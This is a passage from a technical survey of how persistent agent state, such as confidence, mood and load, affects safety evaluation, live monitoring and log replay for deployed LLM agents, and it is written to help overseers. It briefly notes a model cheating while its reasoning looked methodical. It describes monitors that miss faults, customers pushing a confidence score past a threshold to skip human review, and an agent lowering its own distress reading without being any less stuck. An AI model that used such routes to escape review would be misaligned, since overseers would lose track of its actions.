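Even a long series of measurements can mislead, because the agent's inputs may change over time. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports that the trend over time in a deployed email agent came from changes in the incoming email, not from the agent's growing memory. Similarly, a refund agent would seem to drift every January, when people return Christmas presents, even if the agent itself had not changed.

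No published study appears to have repeated the same tests for months on a deployed agent with a mood, confidence or load variable. A convincing study would also have to test a fresh copy of the agent on the same days and with the same inputs, because only a difference between the two copies could be attributed to accumulated state.

### What a test before release covers

A test before release normally certifies only the fresh state x₀ and the few other states that the test tasks happen to produce. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2026), in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, extends this point to systems that keep training while in use, and concludes that the evaluation "has a half-life". Evaluators test a model, write a report and assume that customers will get the same model. In the essay's hypothetical example, a coding assistant refuses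 to write malware when evaluators test it. Over the next six months, users occasionally push back on refusals, some of them for legitimate reasons. Because the model trains on user satisfaction, it gradually learns over thousands of interactions to refuse less, without anyone attacking it.

The Oxford argument applies explicitly to changed weights, not to memory. An operator can delete a harmful document that an agent looks up, but nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful lesson from a model's weights. This seems right about repair. A developer can go back to an older set of weights, but that discards everything the model has learned since. If the weights are fixed, a developer can delete the records and restore exactly the tested agent.

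But being able to repair an agent doesn't keep its earlier test results valid. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the agents' weights did not change, yet their earlier safety results no longer described them. Deleting a record also helps only if the operator finds everything that came from it, and in Tallam's reversion experiment the agent kept much of its changed style after its original self-description was restored. Evaluations of agents with changing records go out of date too, though the operator has better ways to find out what changed.

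*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* distinguishes changes to an agent by whether people can read them and whether they can take the agent arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested. A confidence value between 0 and 1 is readable and bounded. A store of notes is also readable, but its contents can grow and change without limit unless the scaffold caps it. Continual training of the weights is the worst case because the changes are unreadable and potentially unbounded.

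The Oxford essay's suggested remedies include limits on how far a system may move from its tested state, automatic retesting when it exceeds them, and logs of what it has learned. Another is to separate the parts that hold safety behaviour from the parts that learn. Constant testing has a drawback, because a system that learns from every interaction will also learn from its tests.

### Testing the path as well as the start

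*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, sets out a research programme to address this problem. The paper is not independent of the Oxford essay, because Fazl Barez wrote the essay and co-wrote the paper. The programme covers systems that change through the contents of a conversation or through stored records, as well as through their weights. Since nobody can run a full evaluation after every update of every user's copy, the paper proposes studying the paths that a system can take.

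Before release, evaluators would run many copies of the system through long series of interactions in a sandbox. Some series would follow a script, some would involve simulated users who react to the system, and some would let the system choose its own next step. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch off learning, test each copy's capabilities and tendencies, and then let it continue. The results would show which kinds of behaviour ordinary use can lead to, and how often. The evaluators would also use the results to train a monitor that uses a deployed system's current state and likely inputs to predict how its behaviour will change.

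Pacchiardi and colleagues name two reasons the plan could fail. The system may be chaotic, so that tiny differences in its state grow until prediction fails, as in weather forecasting. It may also have several attractors, conditions a system tends to stay in once it gets near them. Sandbox runs that all end in one attractor provide no information about the others.

The refund agent can have this second problem with only one variable. Suppose staff check every decision while confidence is below 0.60 and none above it, and the agent is right just 30% of the time. Its confidence hovers around 0.30, but four successes in a row, which have a probability of 0.8%, would raise it to 0.63. Then the checks stop, every decision counts as a success, and confidence climbs towards 1 and stays there. A sandbox run of 50 tasks would usually end before the checks stop, while they would probably stop at some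 point during 500 tasks in service.

The paper advises developers to prefer designs that people can evaluate. It suggests a contractive update rule, which brings any two states closer together when they receive the same inputs. A moving average does this. But the feedback through staff, customers and tasks can still have a g above 1, so choosing a contractive rule controls only the part of the loop that runs in the scaffold. The paper also suggests stopping the system from learning beyond the horizon over which prediction works, and pausing or rolling back learning when a monitor can no longer track the system. It offers these proposals without experiments, and whether real agents are chaotic or have hidden attractors has yet to be measured.

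*Behavioral Continuity in Agentic LLMs* introduces EMSA (Engineering Mental Structure API), a design with some supporting results. EMSA stores the agent's identity, constraints, goals and level of abstraction outside the model in a form that people can audit, and only a deterministic state machine (a program that moves between defined states by fixed rules) controls them. The paper also introduces the Drift Test Suite, which has five stress tests and six measures, covering for example whether the agent keeps its identity, falls back on generic templates, and returns to its goal after a distraction.

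Across five models from four providers, agents with EMSA had the highest identity stability. The effect was strongest when a user directly attacked the agent's identity. Under these attacks, all five EMSA agents kept their operating rules while all five ordinary agents abandoned theirs, and the stability score was 0.096 higher on average with EMSA. A longer context made continuity worse in every model.

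The paper concludes that stability depends on controlling state and not on memory, but five test cases are limited evidence for such a broad claim. The tests cover conversations of many turns, and months of service could bring other problems. EMSA's variables also differ from mood or confidence because they are supposed to change only when a rule changes them, whereas a confidence value is useless if it doesn't respond to events. EMSA is therefore better evidence for keeping an agent's constraints in explicit state than for the safety of a value that accumulates.

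### Tests for an aged agent

Testers can start from snapshots of agents that have been in service for weeks or months. Developers could write an artificial history instead, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that real memories contain long chains of cause and effect that are hard to fake. If a tester gives the same tasks to an aged copy and a fresh one, the difference in results shows the effect of the accumulated state. Agents with the same starting point can end up in quite different states, so testers need more than one aged copy. Copies taken at random times from several customers' agents are a better sample, but they contain those customers' data and need to be protected.

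Aged snapshots show states that agents have already reached. To find out what might happen next, testers can set each variable to its lowest and highest values. For the refund agent, they can set confidence to 0, to 1, and to values just below and just above the 0.60 threshold. A few middle values are worth adding for variables that the model reads in its prompt, because steering experiments in several cases found the largest effects of emotion at middle values.

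A fixed set of probes, repeated every week or month, can track changes in the agent over time. The scaffold copies the agent, freezes the copy's memory and variables, runs the probes and deletes the copy, so the working agent keeps no memory of the probes and they don't affect the next round of tests. Wang and colleagues froze memory this way at every test. The probes should require the agent to act as well as answer questions. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) warns that a check on what an agent says about its commitments may miss a change in what it does.

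That paper also gives a sensible criterion for drift, which is that a difference counts only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs of the same agent. With 200 independent probes and a success rate of 90%, the standard error of the difference between two rounds is √(2 × 0.09 / 200), or 3 points. A fall from 90% to 87% would therefore be weak evidence of drift, and even a fall to 84% would be borderline. With 1,000 probes, the standard error is 1.3 points.

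The provider may change the model in the meantime, so testers should also run the same probes on a fresh copy. If both copies shift, the likely cause is the model, and if only the aged copy shifts, the likely cause is its persistent state. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* describes a monitor that detects model changes by repeatedly querying a public interface and comparing the answers statistically over time.

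A developer can use such results to define the range in which the tests apply. Suppose the refund agent passed its tests at confidence values from 0.40 to 0.95. The scaffold can compare the current value with these limits before each task. If the value is outside them, it can send cases to staff until somebody has tested the agent at that value. The range must be wide enough to allow for random variation. Confidence that averages 0.70 would often fall outside limits of 0.60 and 0.80, and people would soon ignore the constant calls for a retest. The range should also cover the share of decisions that are checked, because an agent's confidence can be high, but still within the limits, only because nobody checks its work.

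### Too many combinations

Five variables with ten levels each make 100,000 combinations. At 50 runs per combination and one minute per run, testing them all in sequence would take more than nine years.

Most of these tests would be redundant. If a variable acts only through a threshold in code, the agent behaves the same way at every value on the same side of the threshold, so the variable needs testing at only two levels. Five such variables give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A variable that the scaffold computes from the others adds none, and if changing a variable has no measurable effect on behaviour, the developer can remove it.

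Where variables do need ten levels, testers can aim to cover every pair of values instead of every combination. Each test of five variables covers ten pairs, so about 120 well-chosen tests can include every pair. These tests will find a fault that appears when confidence is low and load is high, but they may miss one that also requires a particular mood. To help cover the remaining combinations, testers can use service logs to see which ones actually occur. They can then spend most of the runs on common states and keep some for rare ones in which a mistake would be serious, such as a long queue combined with access to large payments.

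Stored notes can't be counted this way because they have no levels. A tester can pair each of the 32 combinations with, say, ten aged sets of notes, which makes 320 conditions. At 50 runs per condition, that is 16,000 runs, which would take about 11 days on one machine or a few hours on a hundred. The results would also begin to show whether the variables or the notes influence the agent's behavior more.

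## Do these variables make live monitoring harder or easier?

Tests on aged copies cover the states that an agent has reached or might reach. A monitor, which may be a person, a program or another language model, has to judge each action as it happens, in whatever state the agent is in. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. A state variable can be part of that evidence if the monitor can read it.

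### The same action in two states

Suppose the refund agent pays a large refund without consulting staff. If its confidence was 0.70, this is routine. If it was 0.55, the scaffold should have sent the case to a human, so either the check failed or somebody bypassed it. A monitor that sees the payment but not the confidence value can't tell which situation occurred.

Often the variable only changes how likely a behavior is. Suppose the agent normally asks for a photograph in 20% of damage claims when its confidence is high and in 80% when it is low. At high confidence, the probability of ten claims in a row without a request is about 11%. At low confidence it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, so somebody should investigate.

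*TraceAegis* (2025), a paper on detecting abnormal behaviour in agents, treats an agent as a policy that chooses the next action from the history of actions and observations. If an agent carries state between tasks, that history has to start before the current task. A monitor with access to the complete state xₜ wouldn't need the history, because xₜ contains everything from the past that can affect the next action, but in practice a monitor has access only to the visible part of the state.

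Earlier events can also decide whether an action is harmful. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives the examples of a transfer to a payee whose details came from a bad source and a deletion that nobody approved. The study applied formal rules about sequences of events to recorded runs from existing security benchmarks. Most of the recordings lacked approvals, timestamps and state changes, so the rules could only flag risky types of action, and a keyword list would have given the same results. A good score on such recordings is therefore weak evidence that a monitor can handle an agent with persistent state.

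### Alarms that ignore the state

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares several statistical methods for raising live alarms and finds that one fixed threshold on a warning score is simple and effective. It also notes that a fixed threshold ignores possible changes in the normal score from step to step. A persistent state variable causes a similar problem, and adjusting the threshold by step number doesn't solve it, because two agents at the same step can be in different states.

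Consider an invented agent that makes an average of 10 tool calls per task when its load is low and 16 when its load is high, because it has to look up material that no longer fits in its context window. The standard deviation is 2 in both cases, and load is high for 30% of tasks. A fault adds 6 calls to a task. If the counts follow a normal distribution, three ways of setting the alarm give these results:

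| Alarm goes off above | False alarms at low load | False alarms at high load | Faulty tasks caught at low load | Faulty tasks caught at high load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 calls, from low-load data | 0.1% | 50% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 22 calls, from all data mixed together | Almost none | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 16 calls at low load, 22 at high load | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |

Each threshold is three standard deviations above the mean of the data it came from. With the low-load threshold, about 15% of all healthy tasks set off the alarm, and staff would soon ignore it. Mixing the data from both states raises the standard deviation from 2 to 3.4, because the spread now includes the difference between them. The resulting threshold produces almost no false alarms, but it also has almost no chance of catching a fault at low load, where the agent spends most of its time.

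Monitors that add up small deviations have more trouble still. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses one such method, called CUSUM, with a baseline built only from healthy runs. A simple CUSUM for the invented agent would keep a running total

Cₜ₊₁ = max(0, Cₜ + nₜ − μ − k)

where nₜ is the number of calls in the latest task, μ is the normal average and k is an allowance for chance. The alarm goes off when the total passes a limit h. With μ = 10, k = 3 and h = 10, the total usually stays near zero at low load. When load becomes high, each task adds 16 − 10 − 3 = 3 on average, and the alarm goes off after about four tasks although nothing is wrong. Raising h only delays it. CUSUM is good at finding small shifts that last, and a persistent variable produces exactly such shifts in healthy agents. The monitor needs a separate μ for each state, so its healthy runs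 have to include busy periods and record which ones they were.

Separate baselines have a weakness of their own, which is that the monitor takes the state as given. If a bug sets load to "high" on a quiet day, the monitor will tolerate 22 calls. It therefore has to check the value as well as the actions, and a published update rule makes that easy. For the refund agent's confidence,

|mₜ₊₁ − mₜ| = a · |sₜ − mₜ| ≤ a

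so one task can never move the value by more than 0.15. A bigger jump means that something other than the update rule changed it.

The monitor's own memory can also fade too slowly or too quickly for the agent's pace. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) concludes that state monitors calibrated to clock time can't identify the right moment for an alarm at the pace agents work. It cites a paper by Manvendra Modgil with a similar conclusion about triggers based on emotion-like readings. As a hypothetical example, a warning value on a scale from 0 to 1 might halve every ten minutes and rise by 0.1 with each failed step. If an agent fails on 10% of its steps and takes a step every five seconds, the value climbs to the top of the scale and stays there. If it takes a step every five minutes, the value averages about 0.03. The alarm would sound constantly for the fast agent and never for the slow one,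 even though both fail at the same rate.

### Five readings in Springdrift

Brady's 23-day deployment of a single agent on a system called Springdrift shows how such readings work in live use. In each cycle, the agent receives an input, may call tools or helper agents, and replies. A safety filter scores inputs, tool calls and some finished replies, and can accept them, send them back for changes or reject them.

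After each cycle, ordinary code converts twelve signals from the agent's records into five readings from 0 to 100, without using a language model.

| Reading | How the software computes it |
|---|---|
| Desperation | Up to 80 points for consecutive rejections of finished replies, up to 60 for retrying a failed tool, up to 50 for consecutive cycles with failures, up to 40 for the share of tool calls that failed, and up to 30 for filter rejections in the cycle |
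| Calm | A moving average with a = 0.15 and a normal target of 85, which drops by 15 for each tool failure and 20 for each filter rejection, and also for failures by helper agents |
| Confidence | Up to 40 points for finding relevant past cases, 40 for recent success and 20 for successful tool calls |
| Frustration | Up to 50 points for failed tool calls, 15 for each item the filter sent back, up to 30 for failures by helper agents and up to 20 for token use |
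| Pressure | 45% desperation, 25% frustration, 15% lack of confidence and 15% lack of calm |

Only calm carries its own previous value forward. The software calculates the other readings from scratch each time, although some of their inputs, such as the count of consecutive failures, span several cycles.

The scaffold writes the readings into every prompt on a single line, so the model receives them without calling a tool. An arrow beside the pressure value shows whether it has risen, fallen or stayed within five points. The scaffold also adds each set of readings to a daily log, and the agent has a tool that retrieves up to 50 earlier sets.

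Brady's example of such a line has desperation at 34, calm at 61, confidence at 58, frustration at 22 and pressure at 31. The formula gives a pressure of 0.45 × 34 + 0.25 × 22 + 0.15 × 42 + 0.15 × 39 = 33, so the logged value is 2 points too low, more than rounding can explain. Brady probably made the line up to show the format, but a mismatch like that in a live log would be a reason to look for a bug or an old version of the formula.

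### Two accounts of one fault

On 5 April 2026, a bug in Springdrift caused the filter to reject every finished reply, even one-word acknowledgements. Over two consecutive cycles, logged desperation rose from 0 to 80 and pressure reached 50. Calm stayed at 83, which Brady attributes to the slow moving average. In an appendix, Brady presents the readings as useful in this incident, arguing that high desperation alongside steady calm correctly indicated a sudden fault rather than a gradual decline. The agent also concluded in its notes that the filter was at fault, and the operator found and fixed the bug.

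Another appendix, which assesses the whole system, lists a cascade of rejections among the system's failures. The output filter blocked all output for several hours, while the readings continued to indicate calm. According to the appendix, the formulas did not originally include the filter's decisions. Brady added them later, and the published formulas include this correction.

The two accounts seem to conflict, because if the formulas ignored the output filter, its rejections could hardly have raised desperation to 80. The second account gives no date, so Brady may be describing two incidents. Or the correction may have come during one long incident, with the readings rising only near the end. Brady's paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

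Under the published formula, a cycle with one rejection pulls calm towards 65, so two such cycles would lower it from 83 to about 78. If calm really stayed at 83, rejections of finished replies probably didn't count towards it at the time. Brady promises to release redacted logs, and comparing that day's entries with the version of the code that produced them might show whether they did.

In both accounts, calm was high while the agent could deliver nothing, so anyone who watched only that reading would have been misled. In the second account, the missing signal was in the filter. This is an example of a general difficulty that *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes: warning signals may be spread across a system's components, and designers have to choose which ones overseers receive.

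Even the favourable account is weak evidence that the readings add much. In the corrected version, Brady included the filter's rejections in the formula for desperation, so desperation rises when the filter rejects replies. An alarm after three consecutive rejections would have given the operator the same information, and an operator who gets no replies for hours will notice even without an alarm.

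### Strain that leaves no outward trace

Even the corrected readings would miss strain that doesn't show in an agent's output. In the steering experiments, for example, Claude's reasoning stayed methodical while it cheated.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) measured a similar blind spot in a monitor that reads the records an agent already produces and stops the run after a second tool error. The researchers inserted wrong but correctly formatted tool calls into 374 runs. The monitor's error check was triggered in 3.2% of them, compared with 3.5% of runs on the same tasks without the wrong calls. The wrong calls executed normally, so the check could not detect them, and they would not have raised Springdrift's desperation through tool failures either.

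In the same study, letting the monitor stop the agent from answering cut the share of wrong answers by about 23 percentage points, but stopping equally many runs at random would have cut it by about 19. An operator who sees fewer errors after installing an alarm based on mood or load needs the same comparison to judge whether the alarm works better than chance. Such monitors do add very little computing time. This one took a median of 7 microseconds per run, while the model took 3.6 seconds.

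Probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, might fill part of the gap. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* cites research that used probes to predict eventual failure from the first round, much earlier than was possible from outward behaviour. Brady had no access to the model's internal activity, and most businesses that rent a model through an interface have none either.

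### Variables that report and variables that govern

Brady also decided that the readings should report on the agent without controlling what the software allows it to do. Earlier designs used them to adjust the safety filter's thresholds, but Brady removed this connection because an agent under pressure could have loosened its own filter just when it was most likely to take shortcuts. Brady also ruled out using the readings to switch models, since this would raise costs and change the agent's behaviour unpredictably.

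Springdrift has another persistent record that does govern the filter. One component keeps seven days of observations about filter decisions and looks for patterns such as repeated rejections. One possible response is to multiply all the thresholds by 0.85, which makes the filter stricter. A stricter filter rejects more replies, which could trigger further tightening. Three rounds would lower the default rejection threshold from 0.55 to 0.34, and the filter would then reject some replies that it would originally have accepted without changes. Brady blames the April fault on a bug, not on this loop, but the loop could produce a similar cascade by itself.

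The refund agent's confidence variable has a more consequential role, because it determines when staff see a case. A wrong value misleads the overseer if the variable only reports the agent's state, but if the variable controls what the agent does, a wrong value can leave the overseer out of the decision altogether.

Customers can exploit this without any technical skill. Suppose confidence is at 0.45 and a customer wants a large refund without human review. Two easy questions about opening hours would raise confidence to 0.53 and then 0.60, just over the threshold, so the refund request that follows would skip review. Each event in the log would look harmless, and the confidence value would change as the update rule requires.

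A better rule is to let the variable add checks but never remove all of them. Staff could review every large refund with a confidence value below 0.60 and a random 5% of the rest. If 140 large refunds a week are above the threshold, the sample adds seven reviews. If a fault makes 30% of those 140 refunds wrong, the chance that the sample includes at least one wrong refund is 1 − 0.7⁷, or 92%. The fault would therefore not go unnoticed for long, even if the confidence value were inflated.

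### When the agent reads its own reading

The model also receives Springdrift's readings in every prompt, and Brady wants the agent to use them. The agent's instructions list seven responses to a high reading, including reducing the scope of the task, pausing to diagnose the problem, asking the operator and doing nothing. These responses are sensible, but they can change how the reading relates to the condition it is supposed to track.

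Desperation, for example, gains up to 60 points when the agent retries a failed tool. Suppose four calls to one tool all fail. The retries can add 60 points and the failure rate adds 40, so the reading reaches its maximum of 100. If the agent sees this reading and tries four different tools on the next cycle, and all of them fail, there are no retries to count. The failure rate still adds 40 and two failing cycles in a row add 20, so the reading is 60. The agent is just as stuck, but the reading has fallen by 40 points, and this can happen without any intent to deceive.

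An overseer could still call that progress, since trying a new approach may be better than repeating a failed one. But a reading of 60 no longer means what it did before the agent could see it, so any alarm threshold based on earlier data would be out of date. The problem would get worse if the agent stored lessons about which actions lower the reading, or if a developer trained the model to keep it low.

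Operators can measure this effect by having the scaffold compute the readings in every cycle but show them to the model in only a random half. If retries, failures or requests for help differ between the two halves, the display is changing the agent's behaviour. The cycles without the display provide a less affected baseline, though earlier displays can still influence them through the agent's notes. Brady did not run such a comparison. Before Springdrift had the larger status block that now contains the readings, the agent gave generic greetings whatever the time of day and delegated work without regard to the health of its helper agents. That suggests the model uses the block, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the five readings.

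An operator could also keep one measure that the agent never receives. Taylor, summarising a report on AI oversight from the same institute as the *Technical primer*, similarly advises keeping the most informative and fragile monitoring signals out of training so that they remain an independent check.

### Numbers, text and latent state

*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, appeared in May 2026. It draws on a literature review, the institute's own analysis, and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, governments, non-profit organisations and universities. Memory is one of its five sources of evidence for oversight, alongside a model's behaviour, its written reasoning, its internal activity and training for honesty. The central finding is that oversight currently depends on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode unless someone acts to preserve them.

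Taylor and colleagues observe that current systems store their memories as text, which people and monitoring programs can read. Future systems might store them as vectors, or keep updating their weights between sessions, and either change could undermine oversight. They advise developers to keep memory in text where possible. Their conclusions are informed judgements about the future, not measurements. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds that developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight relies on, so some of the loss of oversight could go unnoticed.

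The institute has since tested some of these expectations on frontier models before their release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. This finding is not specific to memory.

According to *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), latent memory adds less delay than text and can preserve fine detail that a written summary would lose. Developers may therefore adopt it to make agents faster and better, and harder monitoring would be a side effect.

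A readable number is the easiest of the three forms to monitor. At every step, software can check that the number is within its limits, hasn't jumped by more than the largest possible amount, and follows the update rule, all with very little computation. But someone who sees a confidence of 0.55 can't tell from the number alone whether customers have changed, a tool has broken, or the model has become worse at its job.

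A text record can contain the reason, for example that the courier's tracking page has been down since Tuesday. Monitoring it takes a person or another language model, and either can miss a line in forty pages. The visible text may also be incomplete. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited the memory of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika using invented users with unusual personal details, so any detail that came up later must have come from memory. The memory that users could inspect contained about 20% fewer kinds of personal detail than the agents had stored. After the researchers deleted everything they could, all five agents still revealed some of it.

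Jarin and colleagues also found that text can enter memory by accident. When their invented users pasted in material that contained phrases like "remember", Copilot stored 25% more personal details and Claude 15% more. The audit had two such users and covered personal facts, not moods or workloads. Still, an agent's visible notes may leave out part of its memory and may include things nobody meant it to keep.

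When state is latent, a monitor can rely only on probes and behaviour. A probe needs examples of the condition it should detect, and it may stop working if the weights keep changing, because the internal patterns it learned will have shifted. Taylor lists measuring these shifts among the most needed research.

A readable variable can also make live monitoring easier, because the monitor can use it to predict what the agent will do and compare that with what it does. Suppose a refund agent normally asks for photographs in 20% of damage claims when its confidence is high. If it asks for them in 50 of the next 100 claims while its confidence is still high, chance is an unlikely explanation, because the expected number is 20 with a standard deviation of 4. The confidence value can't explain the increase either, so an investigator would know to look for another cause, such as a different mix of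 claims, a new model version, or notes and latent state that the monitor can't read.

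## What must be logged so that a decision can be reconstructed?

If an investigator can't explain a series of odd decisions from an agent's confidence value, they have to work from what the scaffold logged at the time. What the scaffold should have logged depends on whether the investigator wants to show what the agent did, replay the run from its record, or find out what the agent would have done under other conditions. People call all three "replay", but each requires different records.

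### Showing, replaying and testing alternatives

Suppose the refund agent approved a large refund that turned out to be fraudulent. To show what happened, an auditor needs the customer's message, the prompt, the model's reply, the tool calls with their results, and the confidence value, in order, but does not need to rerun anything. In the design proposal *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) sensibly argue that the log should let people reconstruct what the agent could have known at a given moment. The scaffold therefore has to record which notes and documents it retrieved and which filters it applied. If it condensed any notes or documents, it also has to record the originals and the version of the summariser.

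To replay the run, an engineer also needs the code and everything else it read, such as clock times and random numbers. The scaffold can then run again on the recorded values, which is a good way to find a bug in the code that builds prompts or updates confidence.

To find out whether the agent would have acted differently at another confidence value, someone has to change the value and run the agent forward with a live model. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a procedure that changes one step, reruns the rest of the trajectory, and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Shah points out that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the step where the agent decided on it. With a persistent variable, the agent may have made that decision in an earlier task.

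The number of model runs such a test needs depends on how the variable affects the decision. If code sends a case to staff whenever the value is below 0.60, an investigator can tell without running the model that 0.55 would have sent it there. But if the scaffold only writes the value into the prompt, and the model approves 80% of such refunds at one value and 60% at another, the investigator would need about 80 runs at each value for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

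In many studies of agent failure, a person or a language model reads finished transcripts and names the cause, without re-running the agent to test it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this the correlational trap. One of their examples is a study that sorted failures in more than 3,100 trajectories into seven categories, including one for errors that accumulate through the agent's history, but never restarted an agent from an intermediate state. Shah cites a benchmark on which the best methods identify the responsible step about 14% of the time. *CausalFlow* (2026) intervenes on single steps and re-executes what follows, but where no program can execute the later steps, it predicts them, which gives weaker evidence than executing them.

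### How an event-sourced log works

Many scaffolds keep the agent's state in one place and write a log in another, so the two can disagree. Event sourcing, an established technique in data systems, treats the log as the only original and computes the state from it. Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, applies the technique to agents in a system called ActiveGraph. For the refund agent it would work as follows:

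1. Whenever something happens, the scaffold adds an event to the end of the log, and it never edits earlier events. Each event has an identifier, a type, its content, a timestamp, the person or component that produced it, and a pointer to the event that caused it.
2. The scaffold computes the current state by going through the log from the beginning. If confidence was 0.647, a recorded failure takes it to 0.55 and a recorded success then takes it to 0.6175.
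3. Before each model call, the scaffold computes a hash of the whole request, including the instructions, the messages, the model's name and the tool definitions. It stores the model's response in the log under that hash. It stores tool responses under the tool's name and a hash of the arguments.
4. During a replay, the scaffold looks up each request by its hash. If it finds a match, it uses the recorded response and makes no new call.

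A hash changes if any character of the request changes. If the scaffold writes confidence into the prompt, a replay that starts from the wrong value will find no match, which exposes the mistake. A value that acts only through a threshold in code doesn't appear in the request, so the lookup won't expose an error in it.

ActiveGraph has two replay modes. Permissive replay restores the recorded events and reuses recorded responses where the hashes match. If a hash doesn't match, for example because someone edited a prompt, it calls the model again and adds the result as a new event. Strict replay reruns the agent's code, compares each new event with the recorded one, and stops at the first difference. If a developer had changed the weight in the confidence formula since the original run, strict replay would stop at the first update with a different result, while permissive replay could finish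 without an error.

Strict replay requires code that gives the same result every time, so the code may not read the clock or draw random numbers directly. It has to take these values from the log or from a generator that the system controls. If a mood fades with clock time, as in Sentipolis, the fading would have to be calculated from the recorded timestamps. Nakajima acknowledges that nothing enforces this rule when programmers write the code, so violations appear only in a later replay.

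In a demonstration, the system researched three companies and produced 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Two runs gave identical logs, but all the responses came from stored files, so this shows that the mechanism works, but not that a live agent would behave consistently. The system has no checkpoints yet, so every replay starts at the first event, which would become a burden for an agent that had run for years.

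### A replay repeats the record, not the model

In a strict replay, the scaffold supplies the recorded model response. If the log contains an approval, the refund agent will therefore approve the refund every time, even if the live model would have approved only six out of ten such requests. A successful strict replay is good evidence that the code and the recorded responses account for the logged events, but it doesn't show how likely the decision was.

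Nakajima states clearly that only the replay is deterministic, not the agent. But one field in the example log labels a model request "deterministic" alongside a temperature of zero, which could mislead an auditor because live models give varying answers even at that setting.

An event log also reduces the number of live calls needed to test alternatives. An investigator can fork a run by copying the log up to a chosen event, changing something, and continuing with live calls. In a run of 200 steps, a fork at step 150 needs live calls only for the last 50 steps. But the investigator still has to run many forks with the change and many without it.

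Practice lags somewhat behind these designs. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) evaluated an open-source recorder that captures agent runs for audit. The recorder's replays made no live model calls in any of ten scenarios, but only two of ten runs that used tools could finish, because the recorder did not yet supply recorded tool results. The recordings contained all the expected model calls, but on average only 65% of the types of evidence that each scenario should have produced.

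A month later, Seyedkazemi Ardebili published a technical report on a newer version that does supply many tool results, but the report includes no new evaluation. Three of the version's five replay modes don't execute anything. "Forensic" replay displays the record, "semantic" replay compares recorded responses by how similar their wording is, and "exact" replay checks only whether a run meets the conditions for exact repetition. An auditor who is told that a run passed exact replay should therefore ask what was executed. An experimental mode for testing alternatives can substitute model responses in a new run, but substituting a tool result changes only the output file. This mode therefore can't yet show what the refund agent would have done if the courier's tracking page had given a different answer.

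### Where a mood or confidence value fits

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, divide the things that a step depends on into three classes. Deterministic dependencies give the same result whenever the code runs again. Some other dependencies vary, but the scaffold can capture them in a snapshot and supply them during a replay. Uncaptured non-deterministic dependencies are beyond the reach of any replay. Rhodes and Kang don't discuss moods, but their classes apply easily to the variables described so far:

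| Part of the variable | Class | What the scaffold has to store |
|---|---|---|
| The arithmetic of a moving average | Deterministic | The version of the rule and its weight |
| Confidence at the start of a task | Capturable | The value |
| A mood description that a model call rewrites | Capturable | The model's response |
| Queue length read from a live system and not saved | Uncaptured | The reading, which nobody can recover later |

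Most of these variables are therefore easy to replay if somebody remembers to store them. Forgetting is a real risk because the checks in Rhodes and Kang's system cover only the inputs that programmers have declared. If nobody declared the confidence value, the record could pass every check and the replay could still differ from the original run. Rhodes and Kang prove that no check on the record alone can rule this out, and they assume that every input is declared, which operators have to ensure. One practical test is to replay some runs on a fresh machine, where any forgotten state will be missing.

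The design stores a hash of the agent's memory with each run. A hash can confirm that a surviving copy is the right one, but it can't restore a lost copy. The exception is a value with few possibilities. A confidence score from 0 to 1, recorded to four decimal places, has only 10,001 possible values, so anyone can hash them all and find the match. A plain hash therefore doesn't keep such a value secret.

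Text takes up most of the storage in a log. In Rhodes and Kang's prototype, a typical run of eight events took 1.1 KB after compression, or about 330 MB for 10,000 runs a day over 30 days. Captured inputs such as documents and tool results could add ten to a hundred times as much. State variables add only a few numbers per task, so storage is hardly a reason to leave them out, though it may be a reason to discard old prompts. The prototype also added about 2.7 milliseconds per run, which is negligible next to a model call that takes seconds.

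### Financial agents with faulty logs

Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 recorded agent runs to measure how far repeated runs of the same case agreed. The runs covered two synthetic tasks, one about suspicious transactions and the other about errors in financial data. On the data-error task, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same recorded decision in all three trials for 84% of cases, but used the same sequence of tools for only 26%.

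A reviewer would want the tool outputs to explain these differences, but the logs often omitted them. Whenever the decisions in a case varied, the test program rewrote the logs for that case and left the lists of tool outputs empty, so the outputs were missing from the cases that most needed explaining.

The recorded decisions were also unreliable. If the program couldn't find a permitted decision in the model's reply, it recorded "investigate" for transactions and "quarantine" for data errors by default. The logs don't mark which decisions were defaults, so some of the agreement between runs may come from defaults rather than the model's own decisions. The logs also listed a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the program never sent that setting.

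If the scaffold can't load a state variable, such as a refund agent's confidence, and uses 0.70 instead, the log has to mark that number as a default. The log should also record the threshold that the code applied, which may differ from the one in the settings file.

In a follow-up paper, *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) deliberately damaged copies of good logs from 48 runs. Repeated runs of the same case had agreed perfectly, and they still did after the first tool call, or every tool call, was deleted, because the same calls were missing from each log. A check of the log's format accepted all the damaged copies. A check for required tools caught half of them, and only a comparison with a second record, made when each tool finished, caught them all.

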